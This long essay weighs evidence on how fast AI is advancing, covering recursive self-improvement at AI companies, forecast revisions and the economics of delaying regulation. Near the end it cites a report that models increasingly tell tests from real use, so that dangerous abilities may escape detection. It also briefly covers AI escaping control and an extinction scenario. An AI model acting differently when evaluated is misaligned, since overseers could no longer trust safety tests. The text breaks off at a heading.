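METR spent eleven weeks examining this at Anthropic in 2026, with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the results, which METR published on 5 November. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. Its best guess, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*,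 reports, was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives some of the reasons for this uncertainty. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR gave this very little weight. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

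In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic had been behind its rivals, and that catching up is easier than leading.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish real research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes the company's warning that some of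 the gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

In the same report, researchers who worked on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas. The change is small and based on a few people's memories, but it came within two months.

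Whether AI can rapidly accelerate its own development depends on the work it cannot do. If AI made 80% of a researcher's work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, research would go at most five times as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this problem at OpenAI, where computing power could become scarcer and tasks that are hard to automate could take up a growing share of researchers' time. METR saw no major obstacle at Anthropic for the next twelve months, but it changed its mind several times about what the obstacles might be and isn't confident in its conclusion.

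AI models did less well as researchers in a July 2026 experiment. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR set six models to work on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. With up to $10,000 to spend per run, the two best models made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimated that a 1% gain by human effort costs roughly $2,500, so AI was not clearly cheaper. But both models are older than the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic used in the autumn, and there was little left to improve because people had already optimised the training 82 times.

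### Mathematics, and work that is hard to check

Results in mathematics are the best evidence that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. The median answer was about 2054. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

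Predicting automated research from this progress requires assuming that it carries over to other work. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. Checking whether a new research direction was a good choice takes much more work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration around the time that "reasoning" models appeared in 2024, but warns that it may not extend beyond subjects like programming and mathematics.

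METR's November update included tasks meant to test this. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been clearly below it. AI seems to be improving at work that requires judgement too, though from a much lower starting point. METR's Matt Putz expects that it will remain hard to establish how fast it is improving.

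### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* is the best-known case for long timelines, though it is mainly about AI's effects. It distinguishes between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products and getting people to adopt them, each of which moves at its own pace. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to rebuild them around the new motors and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons, and more slowly still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

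By late 2026 this argument had held up better than many of its critics expected. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but says this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling, and asks where the growth and job losses are. In HotNews.ro's article, Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said "enormous inertia" in the real world will delay full social change. Part of that inertia is companies' lack of trust in AI. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record in METR's tests won't by itself persuade them to hand over control.

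By some measures, adoption hasn't been slow. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% most forecasters had expected, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Both sides can cite these figures, which are large for a young industry but small relative to the world economy.

The gap between tests and real work is a more serious problem for short timelines, because it applies inside the AI companies themselves. Using their published data, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on general measures of AI ability are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from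 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Part of Naam's gap comes from how METR measures the length of a task. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project well may be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as ten hours might therefore take one of OpenAI's own researchers an hour. The remaining gap is a factor of three or four, which would close in six to eight months if real-world performance improved at the same rate as the trend. Naam argues that it doesn't, because reliability at OpenAI improved far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the usual extrapolations fail. But four months is a short period, and researchers who see their agents improve will give them harder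 and vaguer tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

The remaining part of the case for long timelines is that physical limits could slow progress. New models need chips, power stations and data centres, which take time to build even with better software. Nobody has shown that these limits will slow progress in the next year or so. They could matter much more to a forecast for the 2030s, when companies may no longer be able to keep multiplying their spending.

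### How the "AI 2027" forecast has moved

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, combines the arguments from task length and feedback. In it, AI agents take over coding and then AI research in 2027, leading to an "intelligence explosion" of ever more capable systems. In one ending, these systems wipe out humanity by mid-2030. The AI Futures Project offered the scenario as one possibility, and Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction.

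The forecasters have since changed their dates several times. In December 2025 they published a new model that gave much later dates. The Japanese editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributes the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, which the new model took into account in detail. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the forecasters moved back towards earlier dates, partly because METR's trend had sped up and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that all of them came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 because of METR's report on Anthropic. It calculates that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, a level it reached about five months earlier than in the original scenario.

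| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI takes over coding and AI research (scenario) | 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo's median) | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | Even odds of arriving before 2029 |
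| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (all the forecasters) | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Critics can fairly say that the forecasts are imprecise, since the dates moved out by about four years and back again in under two years. But forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and these forecasters moved their dates in both directions and published their reasons. The bigger weakness is that the latest change relies heavily on one report whose most important evidence is secret. The report also surprised other specialists. According to TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

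### How forecasters have done so far

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of numerical forecasts with what had happened. They included his own from a March 2025 article and those that he, other experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had given to a forecasting panel. He concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst and AI experts did somewhat better, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

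His own forecasts fit this pattern. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most, but the score had reached 94% by September. Of his formal forecasts, three fell within his stated range and two were much too low. Similarly, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher found that forecasts about software made in January 2026 already looked too cautious a month later.

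Todd's method makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates, because many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026 and he graded them in October. A forecast that AI will score 32% fails as soon as AI scores much higher, but a forecast that is too high can't fail until the deadline. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies may yet prove too high. The misses also aren't independent. Todd traces many of his to one mistake, doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last, and anyone who made that mistake would get a series of questions wrong in the same direction.

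Forecasters in a different survey did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also reasonably close on most other tests, though it was 20 percentage points too low on one about hacking. Whether "almost everyone" is accurate therefore depends on which forecasters were asked and when.

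Todd's results also can't show when AI will reach the later milestones, because his questions were mostly about test scores and revenue within a year or two. Someone who underestimated progress in mathematics might still be right about how long it takes to automate a research laboratory or a hospital. Most forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees they were correct. The record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will stall next year, but it is much weaker evidence about 2035.

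### Large gains in ability, modest gains in growth

Economists have tried to separate the pace of AI from its effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports forecasts from economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Each person gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

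The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4%. Yet the median forecast for annual economic growth was 2.5% in every group, slightly above the usual official and private forecasts of 1.7% to 2.0%. Even if progress were rapid, economists expected growth of about 3.5%, with the share of adults who work or look for work falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. These changes would be large, but they have precedents in the last century.

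The researchers also found that experts differed about the economy of 2050 mainly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, and much less because they disagreed about how fast it would arrive. The modest growth figures are open to doubt, because nobody has seen an economy in which machines outperform people at most tasks, and past technologies may be a poor guide to it. Still, expecting little economic change doesn't make someone a sceptic about short timelines, since that person may also expect very capable AI within a few years.

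### What experts still dispute

Many AI researchers also think advanced AI is far away. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and defined artificial general intelligence as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Of these experts, 42% agreed that it was "too far away to be worth worrying about", but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must have agreed with both statements, so some experts see even a distant danger as a reason for concern. However, only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and agreeing that somebody should be concerned does not commit a respondent to much.

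Field also quotes an earlier survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061. Roughly 40% of the experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. The 2061 date deserves little confidence, given how badly AI researchers misjudged AI's progress in mathematics.

Informed people now have little reason to doubt that AI is improving quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check. They still disagree about whether it will soon be as good at work that requires judgement, and whether AI research will keep accelerating once machines do most of the routine part. Both questions matter for regulating the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. If AI speeds up AI research, the most dangerous systems could appear inside a company before the public has used anything similar,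 and officials who judge progress by the products on sale would notice late.

The dispute over how fast firms will adopt AI matters more for some laws than for others. If adoption is slow, governments have longer to prepare for job losses and to write rules for AI in medicine or the courts. Slow adoption offers less protection against a system that can break into computers or help design a virus, because one user may be enough to cause harm.

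Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about AI that escapes control. They argue that people will not give AI power over important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so slow adoption protects against this danger too. Their argument is strongest for hospitals and power grids and weaker for AI companies, where researchers already let agents run training jobs and write much of the code, and have a commercial reason to hand over more.

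## When waiting to regulate makes sense: uncertain arrival and slow lawmaking

Officials notice when forecasters change their dates. After one of the creators of *AI 2027* pushed its dates back, Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been misled. David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI, had already said in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", though he added that the situation could change (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025).

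Someone who expects advanced AI in twenty-five years has defensible reasons to put off regulating it. Harm that comes later may count for less. Regulators will know more by then, and a law written today may not fit the machines it eventually governs. These reasons are sound only under some conditions, and one of them can favour acting early.

### Discounting

Economists usually count a future loss for less than a present one, reducing it by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3% a year, a loss thirty years away counts for about 41% of the same loss today, and a loss five years away for about 86%. A government that discounted at this rate would give a catastrophe in thirty years about half as much weight as the same catastrophe in five. This justifies giving the later one lower priority, but not ignoring it.

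People often discount far more steeply than that. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares how biologists, psychologists and economists explain this. Some discounting comes from impatience, and some from inflation or growth, which change the standard people use to value a reward. Tannira and Bettencourt consider the most important source to be hazard, the chance that something will prevent a person from ever collecting the reward. Someone who takes a small payment today over a larger one next year may be patient but doubt that the larger one will come.

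Tannira and Bettencourt also show how discounting can go wrong with losses. If a loss grows each year by less than the discount rate, it always looks better to face it next year, and a person who follows this rule never faces it. They compare this to runaway personal or national debt. Similarly, a legislature that finds every session that it would be slightly better to regulate AI in the next one never regulates it.

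### Whether voters are impatient or doubtful

Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, tested whether voters are to blame for short-sighted policy, as politicians often claim. They told Americans that Social Security, the public pension system, would eventually run short of money, and described a reform that would raise taxes and cut benefits modestly now to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. Some respondents read that without the reform the crisis would come in five years, and others that it would come in forty.

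In their own summary, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), the two political scientists report that support was nearly 20% higher when the crisis was five years away. Respondents doubted that the government would deliver, because projections over forty years can go wrong and a later government can spend the money on something else. Timing mattered only to people who had little trust in government. The researchers found little sign that respondents cared less about the future or expected to be dead by then. When they reassured some respondents that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping", the effect of timing shrank significantly.

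The role of trust is less certain than the rest. A later experiment with a different design found only a slight preference for quicker rewards, and no sign that trust in politicians changed it. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* points out that standard survey questions don't separate doubt from impatience, though Jacobs and Matthews at least varied doubt directly.

If their explanation applies to AI, telling voters that the danger is closer addresses only part of the problem, because they may still expect companies to evade a law or the next president to repeal it. In later studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for long-term investments if the law reserved the money for that purpose. For AI, the equivalent might be a short, simple rule and a regulator whose funding the government cannot easily cut. The comparison is loose because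 respondents in the pension experiment read that the crisis was coming, whereas many voters doubt both that an AI catastrophe is coming and that the remedy would work.

Elections add a separate reason for delay. Suppose a politician cares only about the next four years. If advanced AI has the same chance of arriving every year, and an even chance of arriving within 25 years, the chance that it arrives during those four years is about 10%. If it has an even chance of arriving within five years, that figure rises to about 43%. A short timeline should make even a selfish politician pay attention. But it may not persuade him to pass a law, because a law that takes six years to come into force protects nobody during his term and may impose costs immediately.

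It is unclear how strongly elections have this effect. Jacobs and Matthews noted in an earlier paper, *Does Timing Matter?*, that decades of public opinion research had hardly examined whether voters discount future policy at all. Politicians who wrongly believe that voters want quick results may still act on that belief. But Jacobs (2016) finds in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* that democratic governments vary substantially in how willing they are to invest in long-term goods. All of them hold elections, so elections cannot be the whole explanation.

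### The Collingridge dilemma

The best argument for waiting is that regulators will understand the technology better later. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston in England described the problem with this argument, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Society can change the course of a new technology cheaply, but its effects are hard to predict. The effects become plain once many people use it, but by then firms and customers depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive.

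The dilemma is that waiting gives a regulator more information but less leverage, which doesn't settle when to regulate. A rule requiring AI companies to build in a way of shutting down their agents would be easier to design after several years of experience with agents, but harder to impose once banks and power companies had built their operations around agents that run continuously.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for waiting until more is known about the technology. Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* reports that in 2023 he compared regulating AI to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes a fuller version, in which he likens worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. Engineers made aircraft safe by building them and fixing what went wrong, and LeCun expects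 the same for AI. He thinks there is nothing useful to discuss until there is a roughly credible design.

The comparison assumes that there is time to prepare and that mistakes are survivable. The first turbojet aircraft flew in 1939, so anyone who worried about jets in 1920 had almost two decades. LeCun says that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, but will not wipe out humanity. If he is right, learning from accidents is a good policy even if superhuman AI arrives next year. Otherwise, it is a poor policy even with a century to prepare, unless smaller accidents come first and people learn the right lessons from them.

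Economists call a more general version of this argument the value of waiting. If a decision is hard to reverse and its results are uncertain, it can be better to delay and learn more. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) applies this to a government choosing when to limit emissions. More uncertainty about the policy's social and economic costs makes it optimal to adopt the limits later, which is the classic result. But the model also includes uncertainty about that uncertainty, and more of it brings adoption forward on average, so uncertainty is not always a reason to wait.

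The value of waiting is a reason to delay an AI law if the law is hard to reverse, but a reason to delay the technology if the technology is what's hard to reverse. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model the second case, in which a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down. Society learns about the dangers by scaling up, which is risky, and by letting time pass, which postpones the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best protection in the worst case is a cap on how much the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. This holds whatever the company privately knows. The intuition is that a company that goes slower than the cap does so to keep open the option of stopping, and society gains from that too.

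Yet the two economists, writing in June 2026, think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The economists leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would enforce them.

Some measures avoid much of the dilemma because they impose little burden and produce information. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm deciding whether to adopt AI. Greater uncertainty makes it more valuable to defer a commitment the firm can't undo, but it also makes a small trial with limited losses more valuable. A duty to report accidents or to let outsiders test new AI models is roughly equivalent to such a trial. A legislature that is unsure whether to license AI companies therefore has, if anything, more reason to impose such a duty than one that is sure.

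Waiting also does not produce knowledge by itself. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a regulator who wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying any stage of AI development by more than a year. In his main scenario, the final model's risk would be 57 times the ceiling without safety research, so research would have to halve the risk almost six times. That would take at least 17 of the 30 months available, even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the limit on delay. His figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

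Gan's regulator also gains more from each month than a legislature that waits, because the company he describes can stop advancing its models while it learns. A government that postpones a law normally leaves companies free to continue, so the models change while officials study them. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would double nine times during a three-year study. Officials would know much more about the models that existed when the study began, but might know less about the current ones.

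### How long a law takes: the EU AI Act

A government that decides to regulate AI will still not have a rule for some time. The European Commission proposed an AI law in April 2021. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages until August 2027. Its heaviest requirements, for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or help to run medical devices, were mostly due in August 2026.

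The duties did not start on time. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed postponing them. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The final law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, eight months after the proposal, and took effect three days later, less than a week before the postponed duties would have begun.

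| Date | What starts | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 6 years 7 months |
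| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside other products | 7 years 3 months |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to member states' delays in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what the rules required. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that national authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 but in practice can use them only once their governments have set them up.

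The delay to the high-risk duties seems to have more to do with the kind of rule than with how distant the harm feels. These duties address problems such as bias, inaccuracy and poor transparency, which critics of the future-focused framing regard as the real and present ones. Yet they will start more than two years after the duties on developers of general-purpose models, and some of those earlier duties concern large-scale risks from the most capable systems.

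A narrow ban can take effect much faster. The same law that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, after a scandal involving the chatbot Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. That is barely a year after the Commission first drafted the postponement. The ban needed no new technical standard or product certification system.

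It is also evidence that rules become outdated. ChatGPT came out nineteen months after the Act was proposed, while legislators were still working on the text. Less than two years after the Act was finished, legislators found an "urgent need" to add to its list of forbidden uses. The 2026 law also rewrote the definition of a "safety component", because the original risked covering more products than intended, and softened companies' duty to train their staff about AI.

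Slow lawmaking is a reason both to act early and to wait. If a rule takes six years to make, a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be late. But the finished rule will apply to AI systems that its drafters never saw, so it should be easy to amend.

### A worked example

A small calculation can show how much better a later rule must be to justify the wait. The numbers are assumed for illustration and are not forecasts.

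Suppose dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving every year, and its median arrival is m years away. The chance that it has not yet arrived then halves every m years, so after w years it is 2^(−w/m). Suppose also that its arrival causes a loss L, and that a rule averts a share e of that loss only if the rule is in force before the AI arrives.

A rule in force today that averts a share e₀ saves e₀ × L on average. A better rule, which starts in w years and averts e₁, saves e₁ × L if the AI has not arrived by then and nothing if it has. Its average saving is e₁ × L × 2^(−w/m). Waiting is better only if this is more than e₀ × L, which means

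e₁ / e₀ > 2^(w/m).

Waiting three years makes sense only if the later rule is at least 52% more effective than today's when the median time to arrival is five years, 23% when it is ten and 9% when it is twenty-five. For example, if today's rule would avert 30% of the loss, the later one must avert about 45%, 37% or 33% in those three cases.

This supports much of the case for waiting if timelines are long. Three years of research could easily make a rule 9% more effective, whereas a 52% improvement is a lot to hope for. Two people who agree completely about the danger and the rule could reasonably disagree about waiting because they have different timelines. But even with a long timeline, waiting is only worthwhile if it improves the rule enough. If nobody can say what they expect to learn in three years, even a 9% improvement is too much to assume.

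### When the assumptions change

**Early rules have costs**, which this section has so far left out. Suppose that waiting three years would not improve the rule but would save its costs over that time. Waiting is then better if those costs exceed the loss the rule would be expected to avert in those years. For a rule that averts 30% of the loss, the break-even cost is about 10% of the whole loss if the median arrival time is five years, 6% if it is ten and 2% if it is twenty-five. A clumsy rule could easily cost that much if the loss is a wave of fraud, but hardly any rule could if the loss is the death of most of humanity.

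Discounting the future favours waiting here only when the rule's costs come sooner than its benefits, as they often do. If the rule has no costs, discounting weakens the case for waiting, because waiting gives up protection against the earliest arrivals, which discounting counts most heavily. With a median arrival time of twenty-five years, a discount rate of 3% raises the improvement needed to justify waiting from 9% to 19%.

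**Early rules can be revised.** If legislators can pass a weak rule now and still adopt a stronger one in three years, waiting adds no protection. Waiting makes sense only if the early rule makes the stronger one harder to pass, perhaps because companies have invested in complying with the early rule or because legislators consider the subject closed.

Suppose that today's rule averts 30%, and that legislators revise it in three years but end up with a worse rule than they would have written from scratch. If the median arrival time is ten years, waiting is better only if the revised rule averts at least 7 percentage points less than the fresh one. That threshold is about 15 points at a median of five years and under 3 points at twenty-five. The European experience suggests that revision is possible, but that it is slow and may not strengthen the rule.

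**The yearly chance may rise.** A constant chance is convenient but implausible, since few people think dangerous AI is as likely to arrive next month as in any month of 2035. Tannira and Bettencourt's condition for the general case is that waiting is worthwhile only if the reward grows by more than enough to offset the total hazard accumulated during the wait. This condition applies, for example, when the yearly chance starts at zero and rises steadily, with the same medians as before.

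| Median arrival | Constant chance | Rising chance, rule in force at once | Rising chance, rule takes six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 52% | 28% | 248% |
| 10 years | 23% | 6% | 37% |
| 25 years | 9% | 1% | 5% |

Each figure is the improvement that a three-year wait must bring. If a rule could take effect at once, a rising chance would make waiting easier to justify, since little is likely to happen in the first three years. But a rule that needs six years, slightly less than the AI Act's high-risk duties, takes effect in year six if work starts now and in year nine if it starts in three years. Waiting then gives up protection between those years, when the chance is much higher. This lead time can therefore reverse the answer about whether to wait, though it makes no difference if the chance is constant, because it then reduces the value of both rules by the same fraction.

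Nobody knows the median arrival time, either. Suppose a legislator thinks it is equally likely to be five years or twenty-five. Her overall median is about ten years, but the improvement she needs to justify a three-year wait is 27% instead of 23%, because the five-year possibility adds more to the risk in the short run. If three years pass and nothing happens, she should lean towards the longer timeline, and the improvement needed for another three-year wait falls to 23%. Those quiet years are only weak evidence, because even with a median of five years there is a 66% chance that nothing happens in the first three. This is a reason to be careful about calling the 2023 pause letter premature, since three calm years were likely even if the danger was close.

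The example also treats arrival as a single moment, after which a rule is useless. If harm instead builds up gradually, a late rule still does some good and waiting does less damage.

### Price's low bar, and whether it justifies anything

The example assumes that advanced AI will eventually arrive and cause a loss, which many people who want to wait doubt. The philosopher Huw Price thinks this doubt is not enough to justify waiting. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) develops his earlier reply to *Nature* into the general principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before one can safely ignore it.

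His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had warned six months earlier of a catastrophe and argued against the launch the night before. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Managers were aiming for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttle fleet eventually lost two vehicles in 135 flights.

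Price concludes that people who dismiss the danger of AI carry a heavier burden of proof than people who take it seriously. A criminal court demands much more of the prosecution than of the defence, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. With AI, dismissing a real danger would be far worse than investigating a false one. Someone who wants to dismiss the danger therefore has to be extremely confident, and has to allow for the chance of being mistaken. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

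An obvious objection is that this reasoning could justify almost any precaution. If tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone can block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Because the victim can't be certain that the stranger is lying, a large enough reward seems to outweigh any doubt.

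Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, and says that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny". That is largely true. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, cites a survey in which roughly half of top AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. It also cites a forecasting study in which the upper and lower quartiles of estimates differed by a factor of about 100, so no single figure deserves much trust. Even a hundredth of 10%, though, is one in 1,000, which is ten thousand times Price's aviation limit. The comparison is inexact, because people fly repeatedly and superhuman AI would arrive only once, but the gap is too large for this to change the conclusion.

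Price's examples are weaker support than his numbers. He chose disasters that somebody had correctly warned about, and a fair test would include warnings that no disaster followed. The Thiokol engineers also knew the part they were worried about and had data on it. Price says that the difference from AI is one of degree, because risk managers always have to use rough probabilities, but the degree matters. If the 10% figures are mostly guesses, as sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, quoting them cannot fully answer the charge that the argument depends on invented probabilities.

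A small chance of disaster is enough reason to take a risk seriously, but justifying a particular law takes much more. Precautions can also have terrible outcomes. Strict rules in one country might let a less careful one take the lead, and a long pause might delay cures for diseases that kill millions of people. These possibilities deserve attention for the same reason, so the principle isn't enough to decide between policies. It does mean that somebody has to study the danger and compare the remedies rather than dismiss the subject as science fiction.

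A larger loss makes the costs of an early rule look trivial, which removes one reason for delay, but it doesn't rule out waiting. The size of the loss doesn't affect the condition e₁ / e₀ > 2^(w/m), because it multiplies both sides equally. A worse catastrophe makes it more important to have a rule in time, and also more important that the rule works. Someone who accepts everything Price says could still prefer to wait three years for a better law, if she could explain why it would be better and why a weaker one could not serve in the meantime.

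## How demands for evidence postpone rules, and what happened in California

Officials who decline to regulate advanced AI more often cite a lack of evidence than say they are waiting for a better law. The demand for evidence is much harder to meet for some dangers than for others, even though it sounds fair to ask of any rule.

When criminals clone a relative's voice to steal money, victims call the police and banks log the transfers, so a legislator who wants proof can easily get it. An AI system that could help someone release a new virus leaves no such record until someone has used it to do so. A legislature that insists on proof that harm has already occurred therefore excludes every unprecedented harm, however probable, whether it is expected next month or in 2070.

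Officials can act before harm occurs if they accept evidence other than the harm itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm. Researchers can likewise test whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen without anyone making one. However, such tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

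The same report, which over 100 experts helped to prepare, restates the evidence dilemma, which is the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late. The previous edition warned that early measures might be ineffective or unnecessary. The new edition adds that ineffective measures may become entrenched, which makes the evidence dilemma more like the Collingridge dilemma.

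### Rules that produce evidence

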